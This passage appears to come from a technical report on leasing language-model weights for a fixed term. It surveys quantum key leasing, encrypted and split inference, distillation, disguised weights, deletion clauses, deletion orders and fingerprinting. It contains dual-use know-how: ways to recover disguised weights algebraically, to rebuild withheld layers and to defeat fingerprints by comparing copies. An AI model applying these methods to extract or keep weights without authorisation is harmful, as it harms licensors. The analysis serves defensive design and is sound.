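Kitagawa and colleagues leased pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to turn inputs into random-looking outputs. Earlier leases covered only programs like password checks. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) covers keys for pseudorandom functions and digital signatures when cheaters hold many leased keys at once. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) gives copy protection for "search-puncturable" programs. Roughly, these are programs from which the vendor can remove the answer to one input so that the rest of the program does not help anyone find it.

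Several of the schemes concern compute-and-compare programs, which generalise the password check. Such a program calculates f(x) and outputs 1 only if the result equals a secret value y.

| Function | Guarantee | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unlearnable function | Copy protection | A quantum oracle | Aaronson |
| Compute-and-compare | Copy protection, but the proof shows only that cheaters fail at least about once in 10,000 attempts | An idealised hash function | Coladangelo and colleagues |
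| Compute-and-compare | Leasing, against any procedure | An idealised hash function | Coladangelo and colleagues |
| Compute-and-compare | Leasing, official procedure only | Learning with errors, and obfuscation that resists quantum computers | Ananth and La Placa |
| Pseudorandom functions | Leasing, official procedure only | Learning with errors | Kitagawa and colleagues |
| Decryption | Key leasing | Any secure public-key encryption | Agrawal and colleagues |
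| Search-puncturable programs | Copy protection | Obfuscation of quantum states, and one-way functions | *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* |

Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues later showed how to lease compute-and-compare programs without relying on any unproved assumption. Their guarantee holds for inputs drawn from a particular distribution, not for every input.

### Licensors without quantum computers

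In the basic schemes, the licensor prepares a quantum state, sends it to the licensee, and tests it when it comes back. This requires a quantum link between the two sides, and each side needs a quantum computer. Kitagawa and colleagues avoided the link in 2020 by having the licensee prepare the quantum part and send the licensor only its serial number. At the end of the lease, the licensee measures the state in a way that destroys it and sends the resulting bits as a certificate of deletion.

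For decryption keys, *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) uses an earlier result that ordinary public-key encryption is enough to build leases with certificates of this kind. The licensor needs a quantum computer to create the key but can check the certificate on an ordinary computer. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025) deals with licensors that have no quantum computer.

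The most general result is from October 2026. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) shows how someone with an ordinary computer can use another party's quantum computer as if it were their own, even if that party is dishonest. Assuming that learning with errors is hard, this works for every key leasing scheme that has an efficient quantum test. The licensee's machine supplies the leased key, and the licensor supplies its secret testing key without revealing it. The licensor learns whether the leased key passed, and the protocol discards it. The licensor can also issue keys this way. The licensee's machine does all the preparation, but the licensee learns no more than if it had received the finished key.

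Kalai and colleagues also describe a test that returns the key afterwards, for leases with a suitable kind of verification. A licensor could run it monthly over the internet to check that nobody had stolen the key.

The licensee still needs a quantum computer good enough to run all this and to keep the key intact for the whole term.

### Many copies, noise and memory

A licensor might lease copies of a program to 100 customers, who could then pool them. *Less is More* (2025) gives separate definitions for copies that the vendor prepares independently and for copies that are all in exactly the same state. *More is Less* (2026) constructs copy protection in which cheaters with k copies cannot make k + 1 working programs, but the construction again needs an oracle. Pooling also limits how strong any guarantee can be. Ananth and La Placa cite Aaronson's result that copy protection must always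 rest on limits to a cheater's computing power, and they mention the danger that a cheater with many copies could work out a full description of the state.

Noise could make an honest licensee fail the return test. Suppose a leased key has 5,000 qubits and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong when returned. The chance that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²², so a test that allowed no errors would reject almost every honest return. *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (2026) addresses this problem for decryption keys.

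The leased state also has to survive for the whole term. Quantum memory is hard to build, so smaller states would help. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) is about reducing how much quantum memory such schemes need. Storing a state for a twelve-month lease would still be far harder than storing one for the minute that would be enough for a sealed deposit.

### What theory rules out for a neural network

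Theory rules out a lease that protects whatever the licensee can learn from the model's answers, and how much they can learn depends on the task. A year of answers may be enough to train a small model that sorts complaints, but surely not to reproduce everything a large language model can do. The impossibility result for learnable functions may not apply to behaviour that the licensee can't learn from the answers.

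Ananth and La Placa count a program that the licensee keeps as pirated only if it works on every input. A substitute that agrees with the licensed model on 95% of prompts would not count, although it could be worth nearly as much to the licensee. A lease could therefore be secure under this definition even if the licensee kept a substitute good enough to compete with the licensor.

Under the same assumptions as Ananth and La Placa's counterexample, no method can work for every neural network either, because a large enough network can compute anything an ordinary program can, including the counterexample. But developers do not train models to give out encrypted copies of their own secrets, as the counterexample does. A method that worked only for the kinds of network that training normally produces would not contradict the theorem.

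### What is only far off

No known scheme without an oracle covers a program as general as a language model. Coladangelo and colleagues' scheme for compute-and-compare programs hides only the value y and gives the licensee f unprotected. If the model were used as f, the licensee would receive the plaintext weights.

Protecting general programs would probably require strong obfuscation. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* notes that nobody yet knows how to build a standard, quantum-resistant form of it from well-studied assumptions. Kitagawa and colleagues report that some newer assumptions proposed for this purpose turned out to be false. Even with such obfuscation, the copy protection in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* is for search-puncturable programs, which probably don't include language models. A language model gives similar answers to similar prompts,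 so if one answer were removed, someone could guess it by rewording the question.

The size of the calculation is another obstacle. Even for a password check, Coladangelo and colleagues' scheme needs a general-purpose quantum computer, because the licensee has to calculate a hash without disturbing the qubits. The licensed model has 500 billion weights. If it uses each weight once per token, and one multiplication takes 200 logic steps, a single token takes 10¹⁴ steps. A quantum computer that did a million error-free steps per second, one after another, would need about three years per token. Doing many steps at once would reduce this time, but obfuscation would add many more steps.

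The calculation must also be extremely reliable. By the earlier bound, a program that must survive two million runs can give a wrong answer at most once in 4 × 10¹⁶ runs. If each run takes 10¹⁴ steps and any error spoils the answer, that allows about one error in 4 × 10³⁰ steps. Quantum error correction can in principle reach such rates, but it needs more qubits for each bit of data. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, which would also disturb the leased state. The licensee could avoid this by supplying the random seed as part of the input, so that each input had only one correct answer.

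### Encrypted inference with a leased key

A hybrid design would avoid most of these problems by making only the key a quantum state. The licensor encrypts the weights homomorphically and delivers them as an ordinary file. The licensee's server combines the encrypted weights with a prompt and computes an encrypted answer, which the licensee decrypts with a leased quantum key. In month twelve the licensee returns the key. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* cites earlier work on leasing keys for homomorphic encryption, so this part has been worked out in theory. The server would run much more slowly than with unencrypted weights, but it would not have to be a quantum computer.

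Homomorphic encryption produces answers encrypted under the same key as the input data, so the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights. The licensee can therefore decrypt the weights directly instead of running the model. Decrypting all 8 trillion bits in twelve months would require a rate of only about 250,000 bits per second. If the licensor had saved space by encrypting the weights with an ordinary key and encrypting only that key homomorphically, the licensee would have to decrypt just 256 bits. In either case, it could then return the leased key undamaged and keep the plaintext weights.

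Key leasing offers no guarantee against this. In Agrawal and colleagues' security test, the cheater returns the leased key before the licensor encrypts one of two messages, and then has to guess which one was encrypted. The guarantee therefore applies to messages that arrive after the return, but the encrypted weights arrived a year earlier. Agrawal and colleagues have in mind uses such as an employee who leaves an organisation and should not be able to read its future messages. Similarly, if a licensor sent out an updated encrypted model every month, a customer that had returned its key could not open the next one.

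The hybrid would work if the key revealed only the model's answers. Agrawal and colleagues also lease keys for functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of one particular calculation on the encrypted data. But the answer depends on the prompt as well as the weights. If the licensor builds the prompt into the key, the licensee has to request a new key for every question, which turns the licence into an online service. If one key works for any prompt, the key and the encrypted weights together form a program that the licensee can run but not read. Making such a program requires obfuscation, which is also the missing component for leasing the whole model.

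Protected hardware could refuse to decrypt the weights, but it would again make the quantum key unnecessary.

### Deleting a program after running it

*Software with Certified Deletion* (2024), by Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues, combines obfuscation with certified deletion. The licensee receives an obfuscated program that is partly a quantum state, can run it any number of times, and can later delete it and produce a certificate of deletion. This certificate still proves something after the licensee has run the program, whereas a certificate for an encrypted message proves nothing once the message has been read.

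It also extends certified everlasting security to programs, so a licensee who has submitted a valid deletion certificate gains nothing by breaking the obfuscation later. For example, suppose the licensor's program has an extra function that only a secret passphrase unlocks, and the licensee never finds the passphrase. After deletion, the licensee cannot determine whether the function was there, even with unlimited computing power.

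The method depends on obfuscation that resists quantum computers, so it is no closer to practical use than the other schemes that need it. With such obfuscation, outsiders could also check the result. *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) mentions work that uses this obfuscation to let anyone verify both a deletion and the revocation of a key.

Even this certificate covers only what the licensee could not find out by running the program.

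## What the licensee keeps after giving the file back

Even if one of these techniques works perfectly and the licensee has no copy of the weights after month twelve, it still has all the model's outputs from the year, and perhaps smaller models it trained on them. The licensor's loss depends on how well these can replace the original model.

### Saved answers

The two million sorted complaints in the running example take up about 1 GB. Other customers would collect far more. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running several services on one local server, describes a mid-sized hospital that sends its server 15 requests a second for 12 hours a day, or 648,000 a day. If the hospital does this every day and the answers average 400 tokens, it will have 237 million answers, or about 95 billion tokens, after a year.

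Such archives have buyers. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. Those conversations came from legitimate accounts, so blocking suspicious accounts does not stop the trade.

### Training a replacement

A model trained on an archive can answer new questions, which the archive alone cannot. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method, called distillation, in January 2025 to train smaller open models (the "students") on outputs from its own reasoning model, R1 (the "teacher"). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens and lists the students' scores, which are shown below as a share of R1's.

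| Student's size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 91% | 97% | 87% |
| 14 billion | 87% | 97% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 70% | 95% | 69% |
| 1.5 billion | 36% | 86% | 47% |

These figures make distillation look somewhat better than it is. The students could already do some mathematics before training on R1's answers. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would earn 35% of R1's score. The largest student is also not much cheaper to run than R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each token.

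The training itself takes little compute. It needs about six operations per weight per token, so one pass over 4 billion tokens with 32 billion weights takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. If each accelerator performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the server in the running example, which the licensee still has after the licence ends, would finish in under three days.

Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. For the licensed model, such a student would have 5 billion weights. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts. But a developer who wants only a few narrow skills can shrink the model much further, and sorting complaints is a very narrow skill.

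### The dispute over Chinese models

How much distillation can achieve is also a diplomatic question. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models and called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' development. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, based on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, likewise describes distillation as essential to the rise of Chinese models, above all for step-by-step reasoning.

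China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). This defense does not address how much Chinese companies gained from distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) had argued in June that the gain was "oversold". On this view, a stronger model's answers are a good starting point for teaching reasoning, but Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. In The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, a US official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

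The advisory's dates weaken its case against DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. (DeepSeek updated V3 later, which may explain part of the list.)

Epoch AI's April estimate falls between the two sides. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the broad abilities of the best models with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. If so, a licensee with a research team and a large data centre could save much of the cost of building a rival model, while a hospital would more likely end up with a good hospital assistant.

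### Why a local licensee can collect more

A company that offers its model online can make distillation harder. Rinberg and colleagues list several ways, such as capping the number of queries, restricting how users sample answers, and truncating or randomising the probabilities the model outputs. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. A licensor whose model runs on someone else's network cannot watch the traffic, and the licensee can send as many queries as the server can handle.

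The licensee may also get more from each answer than its text. At every step, a language model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, typically 100,000 or more, and then picks one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally meant teaching the student to match these probabilities, whereas developers today usually train on the text alone. The probabilities teach the student more because if the model writes "refund", the text does not show whether "replacement" was almost as likely or very unlikely.

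At 125 tokens each, the answers to the two million complaints total 250 million tokens. Storing 100,000 two-byte probabilities for each token would take 50 TB, but storing only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities, would take about 150 GB.

A licensee with plaintext weights can record all this, along with the model's intermediate results. If the model runs inside a TEE, the licensor can prevent this by building the serving program without an option to report probabilities. The licensee could still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question a thousand times, but this would cost a thousand times as much as asking once.

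### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

To decide whether a leftover model counts as a copy, one can ask whether the licensee could have made it without using the weights directly. A distilled student needs only the teacher's answers. A compressed version is different because it starts from the original's own numbers. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices*, prune a model before storing its weights in fewer bits: they remove weights that contribute little, then briefly retrain the rest to repair the damage. The result may not have a single stored number in common with the original, but it does the same job, and a licensee who keeps it has not deleted all copies. (What the licence allows the licensee to keep is a separate, legal matter.)

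If the licensee saved its fine-tuning as a small file of changes, that file is useless without the original weights. A licensee that has deleted the weights can safely keep the file, unless the model later leaks from another customer. The licensee loses the fine-tuned model, but it keeps the documents and test questions it used and can repeat most of the work on a different model.

If the licensee fine-tunes the model inside a TEE, the new version should leave the TEE only in encrypted form. But that version may have memorised parts of the licensee's confidential documents, and the licensor controls the key. The two sides need to agree in advance on what each will destroy.

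### Keeping some layers back

The licensor could also prevent the licensee from ever having a complete model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates in turn. In split inference, the licensor keeps one or more layers on its own server. The licensee's server runs the model up to a missing layer, sends the hidden state to the licensor, gets the updated one back and continues. If the licensor stops replying, the licensee still has perhaps 99% of the weights, but the model produces nonsense without the rest.

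The licensee has to stay connected, and every token needs a round trip to the server. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds, no answer can come faster than 20 tokens per second, however fast the server is.

Split inference also gives up much of the privacy that the licensee wanted from a local copy. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) found that a server that receives the hidden states from a model's last layer can very probably reconstruct the user's text. It recommends treating those states as no less sensitive than the text. The licensor could withhold the first layers instead, but the licensee would then have to send the text itself.

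Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, propose putting the withheld layers in a secure environment within the licensee's infrastructure. This keeps the text on site, but the licensor again depends on hardware in the licensee's possession.

The researchers also tested which layers are hardest to replace. They simulated a thief who fills in the missing layers with random numbers and retrains the model on 51,000 examples. With only the last layer of Llama2-70B missing, the rebuilt model recovered an average of 78% of the original's scores. With the first two of its 80 layers missing (2.5% of the weights, though elsewhere the paper gives the hidden share as 1.25%), it recovered 22%, no better than the 23% for a thief who starts with no weights. Most of that 22% comes from guessing on multiple-choice tests, and the rebuilt model scored almost nothing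 on programming and mathematics. Early layers are probably harder to replace because their errors pass through all the later ones.

The first layers are therefore the better ones to withhold. In Huang and colleagues' tests, customers could still fine-tune the model for their own tasks nearly as well as if they had all of it. But 51,000 examples is a small dataset. At 200 tokens each, the examples total about 10 million tokens, from which the thief has to learn roughly 1.75 billion weights. The complaint-sorting licensee collects 25 times as much data in a year.

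### What it would take to replace a layer

Suppose the licensed model has 100 layers of 5 billion weights each and hidden states of about 20,000 numbers, and the licensor withholds one layer from the middle. In normal use, the licensee's server sends 20,000 numbers to that layer for each token and gets 20,000 back. The licensee can record these inputs and outputs and use them to train a replacement layer.

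Each token gives the licensee 20,000 facts about 5 billion unknown weights, so it needs at least 250,000 tokens. Real training takes many more, because tokens resemble each other and reveal much the same thing. A common rule for training whole models from scratch is 20 tokens per weight, which would be 100 billion tokens here. With the same assumptions about computing as before:

| Training data | Tokens | Size of the recording | Training time on the licensee's server |
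|---|---|---|---|
| Bare minimum | 250,000 | 20 GB | 2 seconds |
| One year of complaint answers | 250 million | 20 TB | 39 minutes |
| 20 tokens per weight | 100 billion | 8,000 TB | 11 days |

The requirement is probably between the first and last rows. The licensee could store the 20 TB recording on the drives it already has. The 8,000 TB recording would not fit, but the licensee could train the new layer during the licence and discard each recording after use.

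By the same rule, retraining all 500 billion weights would take 10 trillion tokens and about 300 years on this server. Withholding 1% of the model leaves a thief with only 1/10,000 of that work, because the number of weights to train and the data they need both shrink a hundredfold. A thief who sees only the model's final answers has a harder job, because every example must also run through the other 99 layers, which takes up to 70 times as much computing, and each example provides less information about the missing layer.

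### Disguised and partly masked weights

Some designs give the licensee all the weights in an altered form. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, rewrite part of each layer as a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by a sum of powers. In simplified form, that part of the layer multiplies a secret weight w by f(z + b), where f is a publicly known curve, z is the input and b is another secret number. Near a chosen point z₀, this equals

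w·f(z₀+b) + w·f′(z₀+b)·(z − z₀) + ½w·f″(z₀+b)·(z − z₀)² + …

The developer publishes z₀ and the multiplied-out coefficients, but not w or b. With enough terms, the answers are as accurate as the original's, but producing each token takes about four to nine times as long. The slowness is deliberate, so that customers can try the model on their own data but have to ask for the real weights if they want full speed.

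This suits a temporary licence poorly, because the slow version works offline and the licensor cannot switch it off. Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to recover the original weights. When they replaced the protected weights of Mistral-7B with random numbers and retrained them on four small datasets, the model averaged 8% on tests where the original scored 46%.

But the licensee appears to be able to undo the disguise with simple algebra, without retraining anything. Dividing the third coefficient by the second cancels w and leaves f″(z₀+b) / 2f′(z₀+b), in which b is the only unknown. The licensee can solve this for b, use the next coefficient to choose between solutions if there are several, and then calculate w.

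Other schemes shuffle or rescale the weights, or add a simple mask to them, before giving them to an unprotected accelerator. A small TEE corrects the results, so the model doesn't work without it. The corrections must take much less computation than the main calculation, which limits how thorough the disguise can be. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes leave the direction of each column of a weight table, treated as a vector, largely recoverable. They used this to build close substitutes for small protected models. Their attack also relied on the public model from which the developer had fine-tuned the protected one, so a licensor that has never released its base model is less exposed. They propose a stronger disguise, but tested it only against the existing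 attack and do not claim it is secure in general.

Pham and colleagues use a simpler method, masking by licence tier, which sets some weights to zero for customers on a free plan. In their example, this cut a three-layer network's accuracy from 98% to 70%. The masked model runs at normal speed and needs a connection only for updates. Masking lets a licensor sell upgrades, but a customer who has received the full version keeps it when the licence ends. A free customer might not need the missing weights either, since the retraining that repairs a pruned model could also repair a masked one.

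### Running a model on encrypted weights

Encrypted computation can withhold every weight from the licensee. The two main methods are homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, which splits the work among parties that do not collude. *OSNIP* (2026) describes both as ways to protect users' prompts, but a licensor could use either to protect its weights.

In multi-party computation, the licensor might split a weight of 7 into 3,912 and −3,905 and give the licensee only the first number. The licensee can't learn anything about the weight from that number alone. The two sides' servers run the model together, exchanging messages throughout, so if the licensor withdraws, the licensee is left with a terabyte or more of random numbers. To get a working copy, it would have to distil the whole model from the model's answers.

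This approach requires a great deal of computation. *Puma*, a 2023 system that Huang and colleagues cite, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight model. Newer systems are probably faster, but the licensed model is 70 times larger. The licensor also has to run a large server for each customer, so it saves nothing compared with an online service.

With homomorphic encryption, the licensee's server does most of the computation, although far more slowly than with unencrypted weights. The licensor has to decrypt each answer, because the same key also decrypts the weights. The licensee can keep an answer private by adding a random number to it before sending it and subtracting that number afterwards. But the licensee could disguise a piece of the encrypted weights in the same way, and the licensor would unknowingly decrypt it.

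The licensor can limit this by counting how much it decrypts. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so a year of complaint answers needs about 0.5 GB of decryption, a tiny fraction of the 1 TB model. (As with a leased key, the licensor must encrypt the weights themselves homomorphically, not just a short key to them.)

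## Contracts, audits and tracing a kept copy

A licensor that delivers readable weights, or doubts its technical protection, has to rely on the licensee's promise to delete them. The promise gives the licensee a reason to look for leftover copies and gives the licensor a claim for money if one is found. Its effectiveness depends on how likely a kept copy is to be found and on the consequences for the licensee.

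### What licences require at the end

The deletion clause in OpenAI's terms for installed files is a single sentence that covers "the Licensed Materials and all copies thereof". ConductAtlas' *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, records these provisions as a change made in June 2026. "All copies" surely includes backups, although the section does not mention them. The section also does not require a certificate of deletion or give OpenAI a right to inspect. Customers may not modify the materials, so making a fine-tuned version would break the terms.

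Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a model that anyone may download, has no end date. If Meta terminates it for a breach, the user must "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". These include any portion of the model, which probably covers a fine-tuned version that keeps most of the original weights. But the licence also says users own their modifications, and it is less clear what they must delete if fine-tuning has slightly changed every weight.

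Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that licences for downloadable models are increasingly customised, so customers must check what each one allows them to do with fine-tuned versions. The licensor in the running example should therefore list exactly which versions the licensee must delete and what it may keep.

Backups need a separate deletion deadline. If the licensee keeps each nightly backup for 90 days, the last copy of the model expires 90 days after the licensee deletes it from the server. Removing one file from old backups is often impractical, and destroying whole backups could destroy records the licensee must keep by law. ConductAtlas raises this conflict for banks and healthcare organisations. A licence could let the backups expire on schedule, provided nobody restores the model from them.

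### Certificates and audits

A certificate of destruction is a signed statement that the licensee has deleted everything the licence covers. Like any other message from the licensee, it cannot prove that no copy remains. But a named person has to sign it, and will probably check with the IT department first. Knowingly signing a false certificate may also be fraud, which is more serious than breaking a contract.

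A certificate is more useful if it lists each drive's serial number, the erasure method, the date the last backup expires and every derived version. The licensor can check some of those details, and it is easier to show later that a specific statement was false than a vague one.

An audit right lets the licensor, or an accountant acting for it, inspect the licensee's records and premises. The auditor can compare the drives the licensee bought with those it shredded, read the backup schedule and interview the administrators. These checks are good for finding copies the licensee forgot but poor for finding one it hid. An audit in month three is probably more useful than one in month twelve, because if it finds that a nightly backup is copying the model, the licensee can stop that for the rest of the year.

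### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

A contract is the simplest legal basis for a duty to delete, because the licensor only has to show that the licensee agreed to the duty, not that anyone owns the weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, warn that this basis is weak for many downloadable models, because US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could reach through a link but never accepted. A signed licence avoids this problem, but it binds only the parties. If an employee posts the weights online, a stranger who downloads them has no contractual duty to delete them.

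Copyright also binds people who are not party to the contract, but it may not cover weights. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent and consider protection unlikely, because copyright requires a human author and weights are calculated automatically. Copyright protects the program that runs the model, but anyone who has the weights can write another program to run them.

Trade secret law is a better fit. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Deletion clauses, certificates and audits help a licensor show that it took such steps. The law can also apply to a third party who knew, or should have known, that someone had taken the information improperly. The protection usually ends once the weights are public, and it does not prevent distillation from answers the licensee obtained lawfully. Some licences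 forbid using a model's outputs to train a competitor, but that is a matter of contract.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models trained on data the companies had obtained or used unlawfully. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces these orders to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order covered any work product that came "in whole or in part" from the data, including algorithms and equations, and later orders used similar wording. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute dealt with it specifically.

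European regulators have a similar remedy. In an opinion summarised in Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says an authority may order a developer to erase the model itself. The authority has to consider whether erasure would be proportionate and whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

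The US orders have relied on the company's word. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to confirm in writing to the Federal Trade Commission that it had deleted its models. This confirmation is similar to a certificate of destruction given to a supplier. Lying to a regulator is riskier than lying to a supplier, but neither document would reveal a hidden copy.

Wilf-Townsend objects that the standard wording can require a company to destroy a valuable model because a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful, even if that fraction contributed nothing. The proposed test would have courts weigh three things:

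- how culpable the defendant was, including what it knew
- the hardship that deletion, or the lack of it, would cause to each side and to third parties
- whether a narrower remedy would be enough

A licensee's hidden copy of the original model would be an easy case under this test. The licensee acted deliberately, the whole file came from the licensor, and deletion takes away only what the licensee had no right to keep. A fine-tuned version is harder, because it also contains the licensee's work. If a hospital depended on that version, a court might reasonably set a later deadline or order the hospital to pay for continued use.

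A regulator could also order the licensor to delete its own model. Licensees would still have their copies unless the licences let the licensor demand early deletion.

### When the weights contain personal data

A model can memorise parts of its training data, so its weights may count as personal data. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, organisations assess this separately for each party that will hold the data. The same weights could therefore be anonymous for a licensee but not for the licensor, if only the licensor has records that would identify the people concerned.

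That assessment can change when someone invents a better way to extract training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, which develops a reply to the consultation, adds that once a developer has shared weights, nobody can withdraw them, and so concludes that any protection has to be in place before delivery. The developer could test the model against stronger attacks than it expects from the recipient, or train it with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's records can affect the weights. A right to demand deletion would still help, but only if the licensee complies.

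### Planting a fingerprint

To enforce any of these rights, the licensor has to learn that a copy exists and whose it is. A leak in January 2024 shows why it matters whose copy it is. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes how an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately for early access. The company was Mistral AI, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version.

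If every licensee's copy carries a different hidden mark, or fingerprint, the licensor can tell whose copy has leaked. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, describes a complete system of this kind. Several of the researchers belong to the Sentient Foundation, whose associated start-up is developing the idea. Each fingerprint is a secret question, called a key, with an unusual answer that the model has learned to give. Each licensee's copy would have its own set of fingerprints.

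1. The licensor has a language model write ordinary English sentences, keeps the first 16 tokens of each as a key, and pairs each key with a random English word.
2. It fine-tunes the licensee's copy to answer each key with its word. During this training it repeatedly averages the weights with the original's, so that the model keeps its other abilities.
3. It stores the list of keys and words under the licensee's name and delivers the copy.
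4. If a suspicious service appears online, the licensor opens an ordinary account, sends some of the keys and counts how many answers match.

Planting 1,024 fingerprints in Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, took about an hour on four small accelerators. The fingerprinted model's test scores stayed close to the original's.

OML was designed for companies that run a model as a public service and must report every query to its owner. If a company leaves a fraction α of its queries unreported, and the owner tests n independent fingerprints, then

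Pr[not caught] = (1 − α)ⁿ

With 1,024 fingerprints, a company that hides 1.4% of its queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. After a licence expires, every query is unauthorised (α = 1), so a single fingerprint would always catch the licensee if it still worked. The formula assumes that every fingerprint still works, which is too optimistic.

One reason fingerprints may not work is that services usually add their own instructions to each user's question. Cheng and colleagues tried ten such instructions, including one to answer like Shakespeare. With these added, the ordinary version of Mistral-7B gave the right word for only 62% of the keys on average, and the version trained to follow instructions for 47%. Planting the fingerprints with 20 other sample instructions raised both figures to about 98%. It lowered the ordinary version's test score from 0.55 to 0.46,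 although a gentler variant scored 0.50 and still answered 94% of the keys correctly.

### Survival after fine-tuning

A licensee that fine-tunes its copy for honest reasons may accidentally weaken the fingerprints. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training fingerprinted models on about 50,000 ordinary instructions.

| Fingerprints planted | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
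| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Planting more fingerprints always left more survivors, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) improved on this in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* by choosing answers that are uncommon but still make sense. They list the model's most likely next tokens until they cover 80% of the probability, then pick one of the next three at random. The model has to change less to learn such an answer than to learn a random word, and is less likely to forget it. Over 60% of 8,192 fingerprints survived the same kind of fine-tuning, roughly four times as many as in the table, though in a different model. The team planted up to 24,576 in a model with 8 billion weights without significantly reducing its quality.

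These tests used ordinary fine-tuning, not an attempt to remove the fingerprints. The licensed model is also about 60 times larger than the largest model tested. It could probably hold more fingerprints, but the experiments do not show this.

### Licensees who compare copies

Two licensees can look for fingerprints by sending the same questions to both of their copies. Where the answers differ, a fingerprint may be the cause, and a service that runs both copies can refuse to reply. If no two licensees share a fingerprint, this defeats the fingerprint test completely.

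Cheng and colleagues counter this by giving each fingerprint to many licensees. Suppose there are 100 licensees, and the licensor expects at most two to collude. It divides them into three groups and creates one fingerprint per group, which it plants in every copy outside that group. At least one group contains neither colluder, so both colluders' copies have the fingerprint that group lacks. Both copies give the same answer to that fingerprint, so the service gives it too, and the licensor can clear the group. It then repeats the test with a different division. If each round clears a third of the remaining suspects, about ten rounds and 30 fingerprints are enough to identify the pair. In practice the licensor needs more fingerprints, because it has to plant them all before delivery and so cannot base later groups on who has been cleared.

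Licensees who cheat together can also respond less predictably, such as by giving the answer that the fewest of their copies produce. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each fingerprint to a random selection of copies and accuse the licensee whose set of fingerprints best matches the answers. They simulated 2,048 licensees, three of whom cheated together. With about 500 fingerprints in each copy, the method almost always identified at least one of the three. The number of fingerprints needed grows steeply with the size of the group, but a group of ten would have to run ten models for every question.

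Averaging the weights of several copies, a seemingly easier way to dilute the fingerprints, can leave them all detectable. Cheng and colleagues merged four models, each with 256 different fingerprints. When the keys were ordinary English, the merged model still answered all 1,024 correctly, which would give a licensor evidence against all four licensees.

### False accusations

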